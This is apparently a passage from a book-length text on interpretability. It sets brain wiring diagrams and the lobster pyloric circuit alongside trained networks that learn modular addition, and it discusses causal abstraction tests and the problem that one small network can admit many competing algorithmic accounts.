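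A single neuron that excites itself through ten synapses shows why. If each synapse returns 5% of the neuron's activity, the activity halves at each step and dies away. If each returns 10%, the activity stays constant, and at 12% it grows by a fifth per step. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases, but a short recording of the neuron would distinguish them. According to the summary of a van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) on Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's work, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity in large networks too.

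Wiring diagrams of sparsely connected networks can be more informative than those of densely connected ones. Lappalainen and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover the activity of their units from the wiring and the task alone. The typical correlation between recovered and true responses was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. A network with fewer connections has fewer unknown connection strengths, and probably fewer ways to do the task. When the researchers also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

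Researchers can also interpret a wiring diagram without training a network. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) analysed the fly's connections and predicted that six cell types help it see the shapes of objects. He presented this as a prediction for later experiments to test, which is appropriate if wiring alone often does not determine neural activity.

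### One rhythm from many circuits

The same wiring can support different behaviour, and Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated whether different settings can also produce the same behaviour. They studied a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Its neurons fire in a repeating sequence of three bursts called the pyloric rhythm. The circuit is unusually well understood, and its rhythm is easy to measure.

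Their model has three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which makes 150 combinations. Four synapses could take five strengths and three could take six, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. The total number of circuits is

150 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and Prinz and colleagues simulated them all. In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, every feature fell within the range of the real animals.

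All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among these successful circuits, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength the researchers tested. The exception was the synapse from the second neuron to the third, which was stronger than the second-lowest non-zero setting in only 0.1% of successful circuits. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

This is an example of multiple realization, and in a model the realizations can be counted. The exact strengths in one successful circuit explain little about why the rhythm has its usual order, because very different strengths can produce the same order. But the strengths still matter, since 97.8% of the circuits failed. They have to suit one another and the neurons involved. For example, if the second neuron gets most of its inhibition through slow synapses and the third gets most of its through fast ones, the third recovers first and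 the order reverses.

The simulations show which settings could work, but not which ones real lobsters have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues did have some evidence from animals, since earlier measurements had found that the electrical properties of the same neuron differed severalfold between individuals. They also noted that a real circuit has to keep working when chemical signals change its neurons, which might rule out many of the settings that worked in their simulations.

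### Simplification as a condition of neuroscience

Mazviita Chirimuuta, whose doubts about Marr's levels came up earlier, defends a more general view in her 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*. According to Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, she thinks the brain is too varied and changeable to be described literally. In her view, neuroscientists always study a simplified version that their own experiments and models help create, and different simplifications need not converge on one true account. A model's success therefore doesn't prove that the brain is organised as the model describes. She also considers trained networks unintelligible and suggests that we might have to count successful prediction as understanding.

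Burnston replies that Chirimuuta assumes trained networks are unintelligible despite many attempts to break them down into simpler descriptions. He also thinks she underestimates how often approaches in neuroscience combine. The fly model supports him on both points. Its makers could trace a T4 cell's preference for one direction to the timing of particular inputs, and the model combines anatomy with deep learning. Chirimuuta's warning about success still applies, since the model assumes identical columns, simple neurons and a single task. Recordings agree with many of the model's predictions but do not test every assumption behind those predictions.

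### How much biology a model needs

Anyone modelling the brain has to decide which details to keep. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that surprisingly few details matter for working out the brain's algorithms. They distinguish details that limit which algorithms a system can use from details that only help it run them. For example, the amount of memory in a computer limits which algorithms it can use, but the chemical treatment of its silicon does not, even though the computer couldn't work without it.

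They emphasise two details, that firing rates cannot be negative and that firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, x and y, that each vary between −1 and 1. If one neuron represents x and the other y, each needs a baseline of 1 to keep its rate from falling below zero. If they instead represent the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, they carry the same information, but each mixture can fall to −1.41, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.41. Giving each neuron its own quantity therefore saves energy. This could explain why many neurons each respond to one recognisable thing, although the advantage depends on whether the two quantities can reach their extremes together.

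As evidence, Whittington and Dorrell list successful models of the cerebellum, of dopamine and learning from reward, of the cells that track an animal's heading, and of efficient coding in the senses. These models leave out ion channels, dendrites and the precise timing of impulses, yet they account for the behaviour of single neurons. The fly model can be added to the list in that it leaves out the same details.

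Whittington and Dorrell list successes of simple models but do not count the failures, so their list is not enough to show that such models usually succeed. Nobody knows how many circuits never became textbook examples because simple models failed to explain them. Several of their examples also involve unusually well-defined problems. To keep track of its heading, for instance, an animal only has to add up its turns. They acknowledge that vision and language lack such a clear description, that some neurons compute with the timing of impulses, and that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated".

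Some of the successes also depended on more than the few details they emphasise. They cite networks that develop grid cells, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that grid patterns in many such networks depended on how the modellers represented position. The fly model left out ion channels but needed the wiring between individual cells and the signs of the connections. It also needed the number of synapses to get the direction of motion right. A fairer test would be to choose circuits before anyone knows whether a simple model works for them, predict their neurons' responses, and report the failures along with the successes.

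## Networks that learned modular addition

Crick objected to networks as unrealistic models of the brain. His objection doesn't apply when the network itself is what we want to explain, because nobody is then claiming that it resembles the brain. Researchers also have complete access to a trained network, as Jonas and Kording had to their chip. But no engineer planned the procedure that a trained network follows, so researchers have to discover it and choose how much detail to include when they describe it.

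The best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add modulo p = 113. It received two numbers and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Transformers contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input in proportions that depend on the input, and ordinary layers of hidden units. This network had one layer of each kind. Each of its 512 hidden units output its total input if that was positive and zero otherwise. The researchers trained the network on 30% of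 the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

They worked out from the weights that the network follows a procedure with three steps:

1. Place the numbers at equal distances round a circle, so that each number becomes an angle. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Add the angles of the two inputs, a and b.
3. Score each candidate answer, c, by how close its own angle is to the total.

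The score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where the frequency k is the number of steps around the circle between consecutive numbers.

With p = 7 and k = 1, each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their angles add up to 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, which is the position of 1. The correct answer, 1, therefore gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.62, while 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this procedure with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. On a circle, a full turn leads back to the same position, so the procedure doesn't need a separate step to subtract 7.

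The network has only cosines and sines to work with, so it needs a rule from school trigonometry to add the angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 3 and 5 this gives (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97) = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°. The rule multiplies values computed from one input by values computed from the other, and Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to the attention layer and the hidden units together.

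One circle works badly when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer next to it scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour scores −1.97. Some other wrong answers score higher than −1.97, but none reaches 5, because 113 is prime and so each circle's score peaks only at the right answer.

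### What happened when the researchers removed frequencies

Jonas and Kording's chip produced rhythms that were only by-products of its computation, so finding regular waves in a network does not show that it uses them. Nanda and colleagues found waves throughout the network, and 433 of the 512 hidden units each closely followed a single frequency. Five fitted numbers, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million scores. They got stronger evidence that the network uses the waves by removing parts of the computation.

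The researchers measured performance by the loss, which is zero when a network is certain of every right answer. A network that guessed by dividing its confidence evenly among the 113 possible answers would have a loss of 4.73. The trained network's loss was 0.00000024. If the account is right, everything useful in the hidden units' output lies in ten combinations of their activities, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Removing those ten combinations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Removing everything else instead cut the trained network's loss in half.

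Editing the final scores gave similar results. Removing any one of the five frequencies did substantial damage, while removing any of the others did none. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output that the account leaves out were mostly making the network slightly worse. This is unusually good support for a high-level description, and much better than correlations could give. The description is also a mechanistic explanation, since it identifies the parts that carry each wave and how they combine to produce the answer.

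### Why the network generalized suddenly

The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair, but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and it looks as if the network suddenly learns to add.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could look for it earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the scores at each stage and measured how much worse the network did on the pairs it had trained on. For the first 1,400 passes, the network learned its training pairs without using those frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them increasingly hurt its performance, although accuracy on new pairs was still low. The network was gradually replacing memorized answers with the angle procedure. *A Toy Model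 of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorized solution, which added noise that hampered the general one. Accuracy on new pairs rose only when the memorized solution disappeared, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

The explanation relies on weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights during training. The angle procedure can handle every pair with smaller weights than memorization needs, so weight decay favours it once it works. As this explanation predicts, the networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. With enough training pairs, the networks also generalized without a delay. But Nanda and colleagues could use this method only after they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would happen.

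He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar sequence in a simpler network with one hidden layer and p = 23. During memorization, it first learned the pairs that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on new pairs fell from 5% to zero. Weight decay later removed weaker frequencies from each hidden unit, and the network generalized. However, the weights were still growing overall when the error on new pairs dropped sharply, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network they were shrinking. Weight decay can still explain why both networks generalized, but the exact timing differs between them.

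### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that many networks solve modular addition by some method other than adding angles. They called the angle procedure the Clock and a second procedure the Pizza. They used p = 59 and compared a standard transformer with one with constant attention, which always gave the two numbers equal weight.

The Pizza procedure also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. With p = 7, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. The midpoint between 2 and 6 and the midpoint between 0 and 1 both lie in exactly the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 7. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line that the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues compared the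 regions around these lines to slices of pizza.

This requires absolute values, which make opposite directions count as the same, instead of multiplication. Absolute values are easy for the hidden units, since one unit can respond when a quantity is positive and another when it is negative. The disadvantage is that a midpoint near the centre gives little indication of direction. The score becomes

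|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

and the first factor shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. For 3 + 5 with p = 7 and k = 1, this factor is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 and its neighbours 0.39. For 1 + 4 it is 0.22, and the scores are 0.22 and 0.14. The Clock's scores would be 1 and 0.62 in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by keeping only one circle of the constant-attention network at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only its main circle, the network was right 32.8% of the time and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. These amounts varied from circle to circle, and with three circles the network was right 91.4% of the time. The standard transformer had no such failures and was right 100% of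 the time with three circles.

The researchers then varied the strength of attention gradually from one design to the other. Networks with weak attention mostly developed the Pizza and those with strong attention mostly developed the Clock, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change occurred at a higher attention strength. All of these networks were 100% accurate on the test pairs, so their accuracy doesn't show which procedure they use.

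Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They compare it to an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below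 91 is on both lists.

A hidden unit that follows a wave can provide a clue of this kind. If p = 66 and the frequency is 11, the wave repeats every six numbers. The unit responds identically to 0, 6 and 12, so its activity depends only on the remainder after division by 6. If p = 67, the wave does not repeat exactly every six numbers, but adding six turns the angle by 66/67 of a circle, so 0 and 6 are only about 5° apart and the unit responds to them almost identically. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers whose angles are close together an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and several frequencies together identify the answer.

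On this view, the choice between Clock and Pizza is like a programmer's choice of how to store a list, which does not change the algorithm. The reasoning is close to Putnam's about the peg, with circuits in place of atoms. It also leads to a prediction, which McCracken and colleagues proved for frequencies that are random and count equally: the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, when p = 113, six frequencies are enough to give the right answer at least a 90% chance of beating every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. When p is ten times larger, eight are enough. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in the transformers and other networks they trained.

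McCracken and colleagues also replaced hidden units with fitted waves in networks of different designs and depths, and accuracy usually remained perfect. This is good evidence that the networks have something in common. It is less clear that they share a single algorithm, because the description is very general. It requires only a modest number of frequencies and units whose waves pick out suitable sets of answers. The researchers had first expected networks to follow the exact theorem when p has suitable factors. They found that networks often learned only one frequency that divided p, along with several that did not, so they broadened the hypothesis to cover both. The broader version still rules out a memorized table, but it rules out much less than the original.

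The word "universal" also needs qualifying, because the number of frequencies depends on the network's design. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned arrangement of the input numbers develop nearly every possible frequency, about p/2 of them. For p = 23, the network studied by He and colleagues used all 11. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a learned arrangement greatly reduces the number, but wrote that they did not know why.

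A few months later, some of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the pure Clock does not occur naturally in practice. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped all the hidden units that share a frequency and examined their inputs together, before each unit replaces its negative inputs with zero. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each type. In both, more than 99% of the variation in the group's inputs lay in two dimensions, and the inputs formed the filled disc that the Pizza procedure predicts, rather than the ring that a pure Clock would produce. They reached their conclusion after also training 703 networks of each of four designs.

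This seriously challenges the idea that attention produces a completely different circuit, but calling the two transformers "the same" is too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found statistically significant differences between them on every measure. The difference was small for the position of the units' strongest responses and large for one of Zhong and colleagues' original measures, which tests whether small changes to the two inputs have matching effects on the scores. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few units in the standard transformer respond to the sum of the two inputs in a way that the disc does not explain. The results are consistent with both transformers relying mostly on the disc, with attention adding some multiplication in one of them. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids of the two procedures might exist.

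### Why different designs converge

Any good solution must respect the symmetry of addition on a circle. If a goes up by one and b goes down by one, the answer stays the same, and p steps in either direction lead back to the start. Rotations have these properties, so a network that represents numbers as rotations can use one rule for every pair, while a network that memorizes needs separate information about each pair and fails on new ones. Together with weight decay, this explains why waves are such a common solution, and the explanation involves no particular weight.

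If that explanation is right, waves should appear in other kinds of networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found them in a network that feeds its earlier activity back into itself, and showed by changing the weights that the network's accuracy depends on the waves. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) obtained wave-shaped weights with a different training procedure. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues' lines and curves are still a reason for caution, because researchers tend to analyse networks whose structure they can recognise.

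An explanation of convergence can also fail on new tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that a generalized form of the angle procedure applies to other operations with a similar mathematical structure, such as combining two ways of shuffling a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and others then analysed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a procedure that uses cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues count this in favour of their own account, which also uses cosets, but they had tested it only on addition.

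### Questions that need the circuit

He and colleagues showed directly that one low-level detail hardly matters. They replaced the function that each hidden unit in a trained network applies to its total input. The network still answered every problem correctly when the units squared their input, took its absolute value or raised it to the eighth power. When the units returned the input unchanged or cubed it, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is no better than chance with 23 possible answers. The working replacements all have a component that treats positive and negative inputs alike. Given that component, the rest of the function does not affect which answer the network chooses. This is the kind of irrelevance that Woodward's condition describes, and here the researchers could test it by experiment.

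Other questions do depend on low-level facts. Nothing about addition explains why Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 instead of five others. In networks with small starting weights, He and colleagues found that every frequency is present in each hidden unit at first and grows during training. The frequency that comes to dominate a unit is usually one that starts out strong and already well aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Explaining a unit's frequency therefore requires looking at its random starting weights, as with the damaged reading network that spared food words.

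Explaining why a network fails on a particular input also requires the circuit. The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. In the sum 5 + 31, the inputs differ by 26, so on the first circle they are 17 × 26 = 442 steps apart. That is seven full turns of 59 plus 29 steps, which leaves them almost half a turn apart. The Pizza's first factor is therefore only 0.03 on that circle, compared with 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two. If someone damages those other two circles, 5 + 31 will be among the first sums to fail, while 18 + 18, which has the same answer, will be safe. A Clock with the same three frequencies would be no more likely to fail on one sum than the other. It is true that both networks narrow down the answer using several frequencies, but that description does not distinguish these cases.

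The circuit can even indicate which wrong answer to expect. In He and colleagues' network, a version of the Pizza's first factor appears squared, and multiplying it out gives

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) = ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + ¼ cos(2πk(2a − c)/p) + ¼ cos(2πk(2b − c)/p)

The first term peaks at the right answer, but the other two peak at 2a and 2b. When the network uses all the frequencies equally and its units square their inputs, the right answer to 3 + 5 with p = 23, which is 8, has a relative score of 10.5. The answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1. Someone who knew only that the network adds angles on a circle would expect 7 and 9 to be the highest-scoring wrong answers.

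## Testing a high-level account against a trained network

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of modular addition mainly by deleting parts of the network and measuring how much worse it performed. Deleting a part can show that it matters, but is a weaker test of what it represents. A stronger test is to replace the part's activity with its activity from a run on a different input, and predict the exact answer the network should then give. Researchers at Stanford developed this test into a general method based on causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm is a true high-level description of a more detailed system.

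### Replacing a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first forms the partial sum S = a + b and then adds c. To test it, a researcher picks a group of units that might hold S and does the following:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). Here S is 3 and the answer is 6.
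2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9, and record the activity of the chosen units.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but set the chosen units to the recorded activity.
4. Compare the output with 9 + 3 = 12, the algorithm's answer when S is 9 and c is still 3.

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. An output of 6 would mean that the swap did not change the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that the units carry information about all three numbers.

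An output of 12 is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the output would also be 12 if the units held b + c (11 + 1) or a + c (10 + 2). All three give the same output because each number in the second input is 3 more than the corresponding number in the first. A second input of (4, 6, 9) would distinguish the hypotheses, which predict 13, 16 and 15 respectively. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and the units fully pass only if the prediction is right for every pair. Geiger and colleagues also require another group of units to hold c and pass the same kind of test.

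An older method, probing, trains a separate program to read a value such as S from a network's activations. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, the output changes only if the chosen units affect it.

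### When an algorithm describes a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the relation between algorithm and network that these tests look for. An alignment assigns non-overlapping groups of units to the variables in the algorithm, one group per variable, and gives a rule for translating each group's activity into a value of its variable. Some units may belong to no group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing its variables always has the same result as making the corresponding changes in the network and translating the resulting activity. Such an algorithm belongs to the middle level of Marr's scheme.

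Every alignment combines three kinds of simplification: ignoring some units, treating several units as one variable, and treating several patterns of activity as one value. For example, the network might represent 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 with different patterns. Both can count as S = 9 if the difference between them has no effect on the answer. This requirement is a testable form of Woodward's condition.

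The 2023 paper works through a complete example. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is "true" if both pairs of shapes match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. The paper uses a network whose weights were set by hand to carry out this algorithm. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 ways to replace one of the intermediate results with its value from another input, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to replace both using two other inputs. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

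Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy. This is the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a network with only two possible answers will often agree with the algorithm by chance.

The 2021 paper also tested two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time on difficult new examples, and a simpler one was right 46% of the time. Only the BERT network showed part of the structure of an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. Finding this structure helps to explain the network's success, which its accuracy alone could not do.

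### Values spread over several units

A network may not have units that represent only S. For example, two units might each mix S with c, the first with an activity of 0.6S + 0.8c and the second with an activity of 0.8S − 0.6c. Their activities are then 4.2 and 0.6 for (1, 2, 3), and 10.2 and 3.6 for (4, 5, 6). The rest of the network calculates the answer as 1.4 times the first activity plus 0.2 times the second.

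Replacing the first activity alone gives an output of 14.4, and replacing the second alone gives 6.6, so neither unit passes the test. But 0.6 times the first activity plus 0.8 times the second always equals S. If we change this combination from 3 to 9 while keeping c at 3, the activities become 7.8 and 5.4, and the output is

(1.4 × 7.8) + (0.2 × 5.4) = 12

as the hypothesis predicts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, a method for finding such combinations. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and gradually adjusts the combinations so that interventions on them produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The combinations are linear, meaning they are weighted sums of activities.

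### A language model and a price range

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an improved version of this search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price and a range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and told Alpaca to say yes only if the price was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly.

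| Algorithm | Best score | Approximate score with random combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then decide the rest in one step | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check the lower and upper limits separately, then combine the results | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Compare the price's distance from the middle of the range with half the range's width | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Represent the range as a single item, then check the price against it | 0.72 | 0.60 |

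The first two algorithms do much better than the others, especially relative to the baseline. They are compatible, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. The first algorithm's slightly higher score does not mean that Alpaca does not use the upper limit, because it is harder to find good combinations for two variables at once.

If the account is right, an intervention of this kind can produce an answer that neither original run gave. With a price of 9.50 and a range of 1.30 to 8.55, the price passes the lower-limit check but fails the upper-limit check, so the answer is no. With a price of 1.00 and a range of 2.00 to 6.00, the answer is also no, because the price passes the upper-limit check but fails the lower-limit check. If we put the upper-limit result from the second run into the first, both checks are positive and Alpaca should output yes. Copying the final answer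 from one run to the other could not produce this change, because both answers were no.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the combinations still worked in new situations. Combinations they found using a range of 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of 2.51 to 5.51. Combinations for the two-limit algorithm scored 0.83 when they added irrelevant text to the prompt, and 0.83 when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The score was 0.71 even on questions that Alpaca got wrong, which suggests that the model was still making the two checks.

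As a control, the researchers ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights. The highest score was 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer (0.66), and the score fell to zero in every new situation. This is good evidence that the search had found something Alpaca learned, but weaker evidence that Alpaca uses exactly the two-limit algorithm, because the researchers had tried only four candidates. They acknowledged that even a perfect score would not show that an abstraction was the only correct one.

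The study was an early result on a small model and an easy task, but later researchers have used the method on arithmetic. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. For each layer, it tests five accounts of what the network has added so far: nothing, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. Since a single algorithm may fit a network only in part, the paper proposes combining several. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies causal abstraction to the language model Llama and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. So a language model need not use the circular procedure that small networks learned, even where modular addition would suit the problem.

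### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Distributed alignment search allows only linear combinations, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task counts as a description of practically any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

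- The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable for language models, though the second and third can fail.

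The three-digit sum shows roughly why the result holds. Every input produces its own pattern in a hidden layer, so even if we know nothing about how the network adds, a map can work like a lookup table. It matches each pattern to the input that produced it and gives S and c for that input. Suppose we then change S from 3 to 9. To translate this change back into the network, the map selects any hidden pattern that makes the rest of the network output 12. The intervention succeeds whether or not the network ever calculates S, because the map has done the addition. A similar map would succeed for an algorithm that first computes a − b and then adds 2b + c.

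Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be found in practice as well as in theory. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, if the two people are Kristi and Juana and Kristi is the giver, the model should name Juana as the recipient. With a flexible map, the algorithm for this task scored 100% on models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task and do not meet the proof's last assumption. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

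The choice of map also affected which layers seemed to contain a variable. In a small network trained to compare pairs, the score for linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, as if the results of the comparisons had become hard to recover there. With flexible maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. A high score is therefore evidence about a network only if we have reason to think that the network, rather than the map, performs the computation.

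### Many accounts of one small network

Even without flexible maps, the tests may not pick out a single account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit.

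They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as simple logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. There are so many partly because a unit's activity often has several reasonable readings. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count everything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Only some sets of readings fit together into a complete account, but many do.

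The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for units that matched their variables. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more accounts. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect was unclear beyond four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked equally well. These results don't show that language models have the same problem, since language models learn far more varied tasks. But as Méloux and colleagues point out, anyone who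 expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### What the possible solutions cost

Researchers can rule out table-like maps by allowing only linear ones, which Sutter and colleagues recommend if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. The results then depend on that assumption, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. If no linear combination passes the test for S, the network may not use S, or it may store it in a form that the search cannot find. During Pythia's training, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues therefore leaned towards linear maps, but they could not justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may compute part of the answer themselves.

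Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it, since a table is useless for inputs it does not contain. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on sentences with new names, the scores were low. But it is hard to decide how different the new inputs have to be, because the same kind of map had scored perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights. A correct account can also fail on new inputs if the network handles them by a different procedure. New inputs cannot help much with XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from small random variations.

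Stricter standards might eliminate some of the remaining accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network has a unique underlying explanation, given by the computations it carries out, and that a good account should match the network's activity at every layer as well as its outputs. This is a sensible aim, but comparing an algorithm's values with a network's activity requires a map between them, so we must again decide which maps to allow. Preferring the smallest circuit is simpler, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. They suggest requiring an account to explain why the parts it leaves out do not matter, or to pass several different kinds of test. Both would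 take more work, and neither guarantees that only one account will remain.

Researchers could also accept several accounts if each is good enough for predicting or controlling the network, but they could then no longer claim to have found *the* algorithm the network uses. Having several accounts is sometimes harmless. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three hidden units and adds them all in one step. The first two units together pass every test for a + b, and the last two pass every test for b + c. Both accounts are true because each simplifies the same fuller account, in which the network adds all three numbers at once. But Méloux and colleagues count their XOR accounts as incompatible, because the accounts attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different units. An engineer who wanted to disable one step of the calculation would get conflicting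 advice about which units to change.

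## Explaining the behaviour of large language models

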